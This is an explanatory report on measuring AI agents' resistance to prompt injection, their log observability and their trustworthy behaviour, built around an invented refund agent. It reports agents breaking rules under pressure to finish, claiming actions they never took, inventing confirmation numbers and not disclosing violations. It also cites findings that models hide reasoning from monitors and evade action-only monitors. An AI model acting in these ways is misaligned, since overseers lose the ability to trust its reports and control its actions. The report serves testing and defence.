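"Safeguards" here are protections the company adds around the model when it sells the product. Attack success depends heavily on the setting. Attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but when the same model operated a graphical interface, most attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. A vendor that advertises only "0% attack success" may be quoting a result from a setting very different from the one in which the customer's agent operates.

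Progress is clearest on the Gray Swan test, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 22. In the company's agent tests, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. Deployers have to look at both results, because resisting instructions hidden by a third party is a different skill from refusing a user's harmful request.

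Prompt injection tests have continued with later models. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), has a section on them.

Companies choose which of their own results to publish, so government evaluators provide a useful check. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. In some cases, attackers got the DeepSeek models to send phishing e-mails or run malicious software.

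### What zero successes can show

Suppose the shop hires testers who make 5,000 attempts, and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero. The formula for a clean approval record also applies here, with attack attempts in place of refunds. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* that 95% confidence leaves open is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 5,000 attempts, *p* is about 0.06%, which is a strong result against an attacker who tries once. But at that rate, someone who sends 5,000 such e-mails has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, so the test can't rule out success by an equally persistent attacker.

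The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers ran each of 50 attack texts 100 times, and repeated runs of the same text nearly always ended the same way, the 5,000 attempts are closer to 50 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 5.8%. Similarly, no attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, but it could still fail in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, even if the 129 are a random sample of those the agent will meet.

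A larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks like those tried. It accounts for luck in the sample but not for a poor choice of attacks. Even a million trials of its old attacks would have given the US AI Safety Institute only a more precise estimate of the 11%, with no warning of the 81%. For the same effort, the shop would usually learn more from having a skilled person spend a week trying to break its agent than from thousands of extra runs of a public test set.

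### What repeated attempts add

A fraudster who fails once can write again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate per attempt can therefore still mean a high risk for an agent that anyone can e-mail for free.

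Measured success rates are often lower than the formula predicts. A single attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but testers measured 33.6% and 63%. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts nearly 100%. This is probably because some goals are much harder than others. If an attack almost never works for one goal, repeating it hardly helps there, even if it often works for the rest.

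An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work than the first. The shop should therefore have testers directly measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and let them change their approach between attempts. If it has only a single-attempt figure, the formula gives a rough estimate of the risk.

The shop can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If it blocked a sender after five suspicious e-mails, the attacker's overall chance of success, at 1% per attempt, would fall from 63% to about 5%. Attackers can open new accounts, so the shop would have to test how many attempts someone can really make before the block takes effect.

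### Comparing scores from different tests

On a coding test, attackers succeeded in 0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.03% against the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The newer model may have become less secure, but stronger attacks or a less restricted environment could also explain the difference. The fall in attack success from 5.5% to 2.0% on the Gray Swan test is better evidence of a change in security, because both models faced the same test with the same number of attempts.

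Comparing results between companies is even harder. VentureBeat contrasts the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic reported how often attacks succeeded over campaigns of 200 attempts, in which the attacking software learned as it went. OpenAI reported how well its model resisted jailbreaks, which are attacks by the user. The two percentages therefore involve different attackers with different goals.

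A shared vocabulary would make such differences easier to see. NIST published a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) on November 9, with comments due by December 18. Hamin, Vassilev and three co-authors classify attacks by, among other things, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of the system's life when the attack takes place. A buyer could use these terms to ask for a proper description of a test, but the draft is a taxonomy and doesn't specify how many attempts to make or what result is good enough.

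For the refund agent, a usable result might read: "Two testers spent five days attacking the agent. They knew its tools and instructions, but not its detector's settings. They pursued ten goals with up to 100 attempts each, changing their attacks as they went, and achieved one, which was to add an extra note to an order. With the protections switched on, the agent still solved 88% of legitimate tasks." Unlike "99% secure", this gives enough detail that another tester could repeat the work and check the result.

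### How defenders reply

Developers fairly object that the most alarming figures often come from tests that give the attacker advantages few criminals have. Nasr and colleagues assume a large budget to test whether a defence works at all, and they do not establish how much it costs to break. A shop that loses at most $200 per refund may be safe in practice if a successful attack costs $5,000 to develop. This argument weakens when one attack works on many targets. Dziemian and colleagues found a single template that worked, with minimal changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so attackers could spread the cost over thousands of shops.

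A second reply is that no company relies on one defence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how AI companies combine prevention, detection and limits on the damage. Microsoft, for instance, combines spotlighting, which adaptive attacks beat more than 95% of the time, with hardened instructions and a separate detector. Weak defences can still be useful, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

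The benefit of layered defenses is easy to overstate, however. If 1% of attacks fool the model and a detector misses 10%, the combined rate is 0.1% only if the two fail independently. An adaptive attacker looks for a text that fools both, and in experiments by Nasr and colleagues such attacks still worked against several detectors combined. The tester therefore has to attack the complete system and measure how often attacks succeed.

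Some defenders accept that the model will sometimes fail. The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS reports a 1% success rate against Anthropic's browser agent in a test with an adaptive attacker, and describes this as a meaningful risk. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that deployers need to build defences into the whole system, such as keeping untrusted text away from the part that decides which tools to use.

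Permission limits, such as the shop's daily ceiling on unreviewed refunds, are part of the same approach. The shop still needs to measure the attack success rate for harms that no such limit covers, such as the agent sending one customer's address to another customer.

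## How is observability measured?

Observability is how well people can tell from records and signals what an agent did, on whose authority and why. If the refund agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop has to find out before it can limit the harm. Testers measure observability by checking whether the records are complete and trustworthy, and how quickly people and software can find a problem in them.

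### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer e-mails the shop about a torn coat and the agent refunds $150. The trace of this run has seven entries:

1. The e-mail arrives from the customer's account.
2. The software sends the model the e-mail and the shop's standing instructions, and the model requests the "search orders" tool.
3. The tool returns the order: one coat, $150, delivered last week.
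4. The model requests the "issue refund" tool, with the order number and the amount.
5. The gateway checks the request against the policy and allows it.
6. The payment service pays and returns a receipt number.
7. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

An investigator should be able to tell from these entries who made the request, what the agent read, which tool it called, under whose authority, and with what result.

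Logs can easily omit important details about what an agent read. Sure describes a customer-support agent that retrieves a policy the company has already replaced. If the log entry contains only "returns policy", nobody can see the mistake from it, so the entry needs a version number. For each retrieval, Sure would record at least the query, the identity of the user or agent, the sources and their versions, and whether access was allowed and why.

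Authority is harder to establish, because no employee approved this refund. The agent acted on a standing permission, so the record should name the person who granted it and the version of the rule that the gateway applied. For a $300 refund, the record should name the employee who approved the payment. The agent's statement that "a manager approved this" is worthless as evidence, since an attacker can put those words in an e-mail.

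The record of whether a payment succeeded should come from the payment service, because the agent's reply to the customer is false if the payment fails after the agent has promised the money.

### OpenTelemetry's common format

The shop's vendor, model provider and payment service may each keep logs in a different format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a common format for such records, and its conventions for generative AI standardize the field names. A trace in this format consists of "spans", each recording one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows one span covering the agent's whole run, with a span nested under it for each model call and each tool call.

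By default, these spans leave out most of what someone investigating the $150 refund would need. The table compares the shop's needs with two OpenTelemetry documents as they stood in April 2026, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Question | What the shop needs on record | What a default trace contains |
|---|---|---|
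| Who asked? | The customer's account and e-mail | A conversation identifier, if available |
| What did the agent read? | Instructions, e-mail and order data, with versions | At most an identifier for the data source |
| Which tool did it call? | The tool, order number and amount | The tool's name and an identifier for the call |
| Under whose authority? | The agent, the person who delegated or approved, and the rule | The agent's identifier and version, if available |
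| With what result? | The payment service's answer and receipt number | An error type, if the call failed |

The default trace would show that the agent called "issue refund" without an error, but not whether the refund was $15 or $150. The shop can turn on recording of messages, tool arguments and results. It would have to add its own field for the person behind the action, because the conventions don't list one.

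Products that support OpenTelemetry also differ in what they send. Among coding agents, VS Code Copilot produces full traces, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produce log events and metrics. Claude Code's traces are still in beta. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for a sample trace of one completed task.

The format isn't finished. In 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate collection, which also covers the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools (OpenTelemetry, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post for a software vendor (Boyu Wang, 2026), reports that on August 21 the conventions still had the status "Development" and no official release. Under the April text, makers of existing logging software should not change the version they use by default, so two agents in the same company may use different field names for the same thing,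 and a search for one name would miss some of the records. Until there is a release to cite, a contract that requires "OpenTelemetry logs" should list the exact fields.

### Complete, attributable and intact logs

**Share of actions logged.** As with the gateway's decisions, the tester compares the traces with the payment ledger. If 2,970 of the month's 3,000 refunds have a matching trace, coverage is 99%. The tester should also check that every refund in the traces appears in the ledger, because a trace of a refund that isn't there is also an error. Measuring coverage of what the agent read takes more work. If the order database keeps its own access log, the tester can use the reads recorded there as the denominator.

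Many software teams keep only a sample of their traces to save money. That is fine for measuring average speed but bad for investigations. If the shop keeps a random 10% of its traces, and the agent pays $150 and then $120 on the same order in two separate runs, the chance that it keeps both traces is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

**Share attributable to a person and an agent.** An action counts as attributable only if the record identifies the agent, including its version, and a person who delegated or approved the action. If 2,700 of the 3,000 refunds meet both conditions, the share is 90%. The tester should use all 3,000 as the denominator, since a refund with no trace is also unattributable. A filled-in field can still be wrong, so the tester should stage some refunds with known approvers and check that the records name them correctly.

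**Resistance to tampering.** In a test copy of the system, a tester tries to change, delete, insert and reorder log entries, first with the agent's account and then with an administrator's. The metric is the share of these attempts that the system blocks or reveals, separately for each account. One common way to reveal tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

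hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, content of entry *i*)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash and every later hash will no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute the chain from that point or delete the last entries, so the shop should regularly store the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't alter it. The chain protects only what the software wrote, so the hashes will still match if the agent's refund was never logged or was logged with a false approver.

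### Time to detect and time to reconstruct

Time to detect is the time from the harmful action until a person or an automatic stop responds. An alarm sent to a mailbox that nobody reads shouldn't count as detection. Each extra hour could cost the shop $10,000. Some deployed agents' mistakes have gone unnoticed for weeks.

Average detection times are misleading because they usually leave out incidents that nobody detected. Suppose a shop stages ten harmless incidents with invented customers. Staff notice eight, with a median detection time of 40 minutes, and never notice the other two. Reporting only the median would leave out the two worst failures. A better summary is that staff detected eight of the ten incidents within a day.

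To measure the time to reconstruct, a tester picks 20 refunds at random and gives their receipt numbers to an investigator who didn't build the system. The investigator has to establish who asked for each refund, what the agent read, which tool it called, under whose authority and with what result, and support each answer with a record. The shop might find that 17 refunds can each be reconstructed in under half an hour, but three can't be reconstructed because the vendor deleted the messages after seven days. This drill tests all the earlier measures together. An agent could have 99% log coverage and still fail the drill if the vendor, the shop and the payment service each use a different number for the same order.

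### Can anyone find the step that went wrong?

An investigator with the whole trace still has to find the mistake in it. Two studies in 2025 measured how well language models could do this.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *TRAIL* (2025) used 148 long traces in which people had marked the errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to give both the location and type of each error.

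Better methods soon raised these scores. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has the model infer a hidden cause, propose a correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. On Who&When, this method found the decisive step in 47.5% of cases from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of cases from hand-built ones. All these results come from models well behind those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Im's AI judge also missed the forbidden changes, even with access to the trace.

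Such studies treat human labels as the correct answers, but people don't always agree on what counts as a mistake, as Im's two labellers showed. A score well below 100% may therefore partly reflect disputed labels.

A trace shows what the agent read before it paid, but not which sentence made it pay. The shop can often find out by experiment instead of relying on judgement. If a tester reruns the case 20 times in a copy of the system, and the agent pays 18 times with the white-text line in the e-mail and once without it, the line almost certainly caused the payment. The tester needs the original e-mail, the instructions and the model version, but a default OpenTelemetry trace doesn't include the first two.

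### How many of a monitor's alarms are real?

Nobody at the shop can read 10,000 traces a month, so the shop needs a monitor, which is a person, rule or model that watches the agent's activity and raises alarms or blocks actions. The monitor's detection rate is the share of bad runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good runs it flags.

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 runs are bad, and the monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The arithmetic is:

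- real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 109.4 = 8.7%

The monitor raises about 109 alarms, of which only about 9% are real. This happens because good runs outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on good runs produces many false alarms. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

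share of alarms that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A better detection rate hardly changes the result. Even if the monitor caught all 10 bad runs, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 0.1%.

A vendor could make the same monitor look excellent by testing it on a set in which half the runs are bad, where 99% of its alarms would be real. This share would also rise during an attack, reaching 83% in a month with 500 bad runs. Because the share depends on how common bad runs are, buyers should ask for *d* and *f* separately and use their own estimate of *p*.

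The monitor is still useful even though only 9% of its alarms are real. At 10 minutes per alarm, staff spend about 18 hours a month and have a chance to find 9.5 of the 10 bad runs. Reading every trace would take about 1,670 hours. But staff who see ten false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully. If they recognise only 70% of the bad runs it flags, they will find fewer than seven of the ten.

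A second check on the flagged runs would help. If it had the same two error rates and made its errors independently, about nine real alarms and one false alarm would remain. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because both checks would probably flag an unusual but harmless request.

The monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate because staff examine the alarms anyway. Staff have to plant bad runs to estimate its detection rate. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 98%, but only for problems like the planted ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same difficulty with a monitor for models that cheat in tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, estimated misses on cases that people had identified by hand, and presented the resulting counts as lower bounds. This was sensible because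 cheating subtle enough to escape the monitor may also have escaped the people who built the test set.

### Does a model's written reasoning count as evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. If the refund agent writes that it will pay because of an instruction hidden in the e-mail, a monitor can block the payment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning gives overseers a unique opportunity to spot an intent to misbehave, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods. It also calls the opportunity fragile, because developers' decisions could make the text less useful.

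The objection is that a model can reach a decision without writing down the real reason, and recent evidence has strengthened it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked to, can better control what their reasoning shows. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) finds that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text.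 If that relationship holds, the problem will probably grow as models improve.

These results don't show that agents routinely hide their reasons. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), notes that AISI explicitly instructed models to leave things out in its omission tests and gives no figures for ordinary use. Models also still struggled to keep leaving things out over very long stretches of reasoning.

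Giving revealing and clean reasoning different weight resolves much of the dispute. If the agent's reasoning reveals a problem in six of ten bad runs and almost never suggests one in good runs, a revealing passage is strong evidence that something is wrong. But the other four bad runs have clean reasoning, so clean reasoning doesn't prove that a run was good. If a newer model's reasoning revealed the problem in only three of ten bad runs, a revealing passage would still be strong evidence, while clean reasoning would be even weaker evidence of a good run. The shop can use the reasoning to flag possible problems, but it shouldn't present it to a customer or regulator as proof of why the agent refused a refund.

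Monitoring only an agent's actions also has limits. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models evaded an action-only monitor more often than earlier ones did. The institute believes other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. But an attacker may manipulate a monitor through the agent's text, so Anthropic's auto mode withholds that text from the classifier.

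The shop can measure how much its monitor depends on the model's written reasoning by running the monitor on the same planted cases with and without that reasoning. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 cases with the reasoning and 80 without it, 15 catches depend on text that the next model version may no longer write. The shop should therefore repeat the comparison at every upgrade.

AISI distinguishes the quality of the records from monitorability, which is a property of the AI system itself. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A deployer can fix poor logs but can't make a purchased model write more informative reasoning. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers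 shouldn't sacrifice scrutability for capability. Deployers can apply this argument by treating monitorability as one of the criteria for choosing a model.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is a broad survey of the problems people have with monitoring AI in use. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the comments into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column apply these categories to the invented shop.

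| Category | What it asks | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that follow the policy, month by month |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Share of tool calls that fail or time out |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Share of customers who write again about the same problem |
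| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Number of e-mails with hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and directives? | Share of refunds with a complete log entry |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers get refusals more often |

The most basic gap is the lack of trusted standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. Logs are fragmented when a system runs across many machines or companies, and agent identifiers are neither standard nor mature. For the shop, this could mean that the vendor's log records a model call and the payment service's log records a refund, with nothing to connect them.

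Another gap is that reliable labels of what was right or wrong often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist, so the shop can't simply count its monitor's misses. A refund to a dishonest customer may look correct until the warehouse opens an empty parcel three weeks later. Rao and colleagues also describe how hard it is to identify systems that behave differently when they detect monitoring.

The document is good evidence of which problems practitioners meet, but not of how common or serious each one is. Operational and compliance monitoring received relatively few comments, possibly because they are under control or because few people at the workshops worked on them. Participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, and security less. The workshops took place more than a year before the current generation of agents. NIST has not yet turned the findings into a standard. NIST's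 *New Report*, which announces the document, invites comments while the institute considers how best to support people who monitor AI systems.

### Full logging, privacy and cost

A complete trace of the torn-coat refund would help an investigator, but it would also contain the customer's name, address and purchases, and perhaps a remark about an illness. Privacy is one of OpenTelemetry's reasons for not recording messages by default, along with storage costs and the need to give different people access to operational data and to personal data. Participants in NIST's workshops shared the privacy concern. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity could still help an outsider identify the user, as one paper in the review points out.

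The size of a log depends heavily on how the software stores the text. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the log keeps the full input of every call, and each of *n* calls adds one message of equal length, it stores *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 messages instead of *n*. A refund that takes 10 calls then needs 55 stored messages instead of 10, and a coding task that takes 200 calls needs 20,100 instead of 200, about 100 times as many. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids nearly all of this duplication.

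Reading the logs can cost more than keeping them. NIST's participants said comprehensive monitoring is expensive, particularly for long agent tasks, and some said organisations may avoid monitoring because of the cost. A simple rule that adds up refunds per order costs almost nothing to apply. The shop could check every run with such rules and have a model read only the riskier runs, plus a random sample of the rest to find what the rules miss.

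OpenTelemetry recommends that systems in production keep sensitive content in separate storage and put only a reference to it in the trace. The shop's engineers could then see that a tool call took nine seconds without seeing the customer's e-mail, while an investigator could open both the trace and the e-mail. As of April, OpenTelemetry had not yet documented a common way to record these references, so the link between a trace and its stored content may break when the shop changes vendors.

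Separate storage also allows different retention periods. The shop might keep the tool, order number, amount, approver and result of every refund for years, as it does with other payment records, and delete the e-mails after six months, the minimum the EU AI Act sets for logs of high-risk systems. If fraud comes to light eight months after the refunds, the shop will still have the refund records but can no longer check the e-mails the agent read.

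Removing an e-mail from a tamper-evident log would break its hash chain. To allow deletion, the shop can put only the e-mail's hash in the chain and keep the text elsewhere. After the text is deleted, the chain still shows that an e-mail existed and when it arrived. The software should add a long random number to each e-mail before computing the hash, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message such as "refund order 4417" and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

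## How is trustworthy behaviour measured?

"Trustworthy" covers several properties, including whether the refund agent treats customers consistently and whether it would break a rule to finish a difficult case. A complete log of what the agent did for one customer doesn't show either. Testers measure these properties separately because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| Part | Test | In the refund example |
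|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Final-state check | A program compares the order and payment records after the run with the right outcome |
| Doing it consistently | pass^k | The tester repeats each task and estimates how often k runs would all succeed |
| Keeping to policy | Completion under policy | A run counts as a success only if the agent also followed every rule, such as asking for a photo of the damage |
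| Avoiding side effects | Protected-record check | The program checks that no other customer's order changed |
| Reporting truthfully | Claim check | The tester compares each statement in the agent's reply with the tool calls and the payment ledger |
| Knowing when to stop or ask | Goal–rule conflict | The tester stages a request that the agent can complete only by breaking a rule, and sees whether it stops |

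### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate runs, averaged over tasks. The benchmark simulates customers' conversations with a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, so the wording varies between runs but the request stays the same. A program then compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

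If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is:

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the estimate is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. The tester then averages this over all tasks. Suppose the shop runs one refund task 10 times and 8 runs succeed. For k = 2, 28 of the 45 pairs contain only successes, which gives 62%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this shortcut gives results that are too high on average. The tester needs at least k runs of each task, and preferably many more, because the estimate is very noisy when n is close to k.

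An average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. Suppose half of the shop's test tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time. The average is 90%, and for k = 8:

pass^8 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^8 ≈ 58%

If each run had an independent 90% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 43% of the time (0.9^8). The real figure is higher because the failures are concentrated in half of the tasks. If 90% of the tasks always succeeded and 10% always failed, the average and pass^8 would both be 90%. That agent would be the easiest to manage, because the shop could identify the failing tasks and send them to staff.

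The same pattern appears in real results. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks that Yao and colleagues set, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 newer systems on 555 customer-management tasks. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% over three rounds but succeeded in all three on only 78.2% of tasks.

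A vendor can make an agent look better by quoting pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5 four times on each of τ-bench's retail tasks. The average success rate was 79%, pass@4 was 92%, and pass^4, the probability that all four runs succeed, was 58%. Pass@4 is useful if someone can check four attempts and keep the best one, as with computer code, but not if a failed attempt can't be discarded, as when a shop's agent has paid the wrong customer.

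### The twelve reliability metrics

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of time and money | Ran each task five times |
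| Robustness | Resistance to tool faults, to changed data formats and to reworded instructions | Compared accuracy with and without each disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the two | Had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a constraint, and how much harm that could do | Had an AI judge examine the record of each run |

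For outcome consistency, each task gets a score of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of its runs that succeed. A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Tasks that always succeed and tasks that always fail both score 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate reliability from ability. So a deployer can't use this metric alone to decide whether an agent is good enough. pass^k is better for that decision, though outcome consistency helps to explain a poor result.

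Calibration is also easy to confuse with discrimination, which measures whether an agent is more confident in the cases it gets right. If the refund agent is 90% confident about every case and is right in 90% of them, its calibration is perfect. But its confidence can't help staff choose which refunds to check, because it is the same whether the agent is right or wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistance benchmark that involves web browsing and files. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

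Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke fewer constraints, but outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models coped well with tool failures, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. On τ-bench, the most common safety violations were wrong charges and refunds.

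These results are better evidence of a trend up to mid-2026 than of what current agents can do, because the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. The researchers also used only two benchmarks and one software set-up per benchmark, and a different one could change a model's profile.

Their overall score leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. They calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. If the refund agent broke a constraint in 1% of tasks, always at the maximum severity of 1, it would score 0.99, which looks excellent even if each violation exposed the whole customer list.

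### Success only when the rules were kept

Yao and colleagues warned that their final-state check can pass an agent that broke a rule, such as one that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter metric, completion under policy, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes without violating any applicable policy. Three web agents, now outdated, completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% under policy, so about 38% of their completed tasks involved a violation. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% for tasks with one active policy to 7.1% for tasks with five or more.

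Cao and colleagues applied a similar rule to τ-bench. A success counted only if the agent's actions followed policy, its statements about policy and data were accurate, its claims matched its actions, and it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the model and the setting. For GPT-5 on retail tasks, the success rate fell from 79% to 58% and pass^4 from 58% to 24%. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks by 68% to 61% under the original scoring, but lost by 16% to 27% under the stricter scoring.

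Cao and colleagues call these cases "corrupt successes", which is a harsh name for some of them. An agent that forgets to answer a question has given poor service but hasn't necessarily broken a rule. The shop should report such failures separately from unauthorised payments.

Tests of policy compliance also need tasks in which the agent can do something useful without breaking a rule. Banerjee and colleagues at the software company Salesforce give each task a list of checks that must all pass. Some are negative, such as "never call this tool" or "leave this record unchanged", and an agent that did nothing would have passed nearly all of these. On tasks with negative checks, the systems passed those checks in 91.2% of runs but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%.

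Checks on records can catch side effects that an agent's reply doesn't mention. In one run, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. The run passed the checks on the reply, the expected action and the order of steps, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. At the shop, a tester could compare all order and payment records before and after each run and flag every change that the task didn't require.

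However, a run can pass every check on the list and still break a rule the list doesn't cover. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that the existing checks in *τ³-bench*, a later version of τ-bench, don't establish compliance with every applicable policy, so the researchers had to label compliance themselves. The shop should therefore go through its refund policy line by line and note which rules have a check.

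### Do the agent's reports match its actions?

If the refund agent writes "I have refunded your $150", the payment ledger should contain that refund. Cao and colleagues checked such claims across whole conversations. GPT-5's claims matched its actions in 99% of retail runs and 93% of airline runs, while Mistral-Large-3's matched in 93% of retail runs and 79% of airline runs. GPT-5's failures often involved promising an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never calling the tool. Mistral-Large-3 also invented prices, flight details and confirmation numbers, and it reported data accurately in only 45% of airline runs.

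An agent can also mislead by leaving facts out of its report. The shop should stage cases in which the agent breaks a rule, and count how often its final message mentions the violation. If the agent breaks a rule in 20 test runs and discloses it in 5 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

### Knowing when to stop

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios in which the agent can't reach the goal without breaking a rule. In one type, a finance procedure requires two signatures on a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The user has left and can't waive the rule, so the agent should do what it can, stop and report back.

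The researchers stated the rule either in the user's request or only in an internal document that the agent had to consult. They also ran each task with and without pressure to continue, which consisted of instructions to finish the job and, when the agent stopped, up to six automatic messages telling it to resume work. The table shows the average share of runs in which 12 open models broke the rule.

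| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents that broke a rule had rarely overlooked it. In 98.3% of violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 89% of a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Half of the additional violations came before any automatic message, so an instruction to finish the job is risky even if no such message sends the agent back to work.

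Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%, so no model was close to the average. A deployer therefore gains a lot from testing its own model, and should do so with the same instructions as in production, including any sentence like "don't stop until the task is done". The deployer could also repeat its most important limits in the agent's standing instructions. These experiments suggest that this would help, although they tested rules in the user's request, not in standing instructions.

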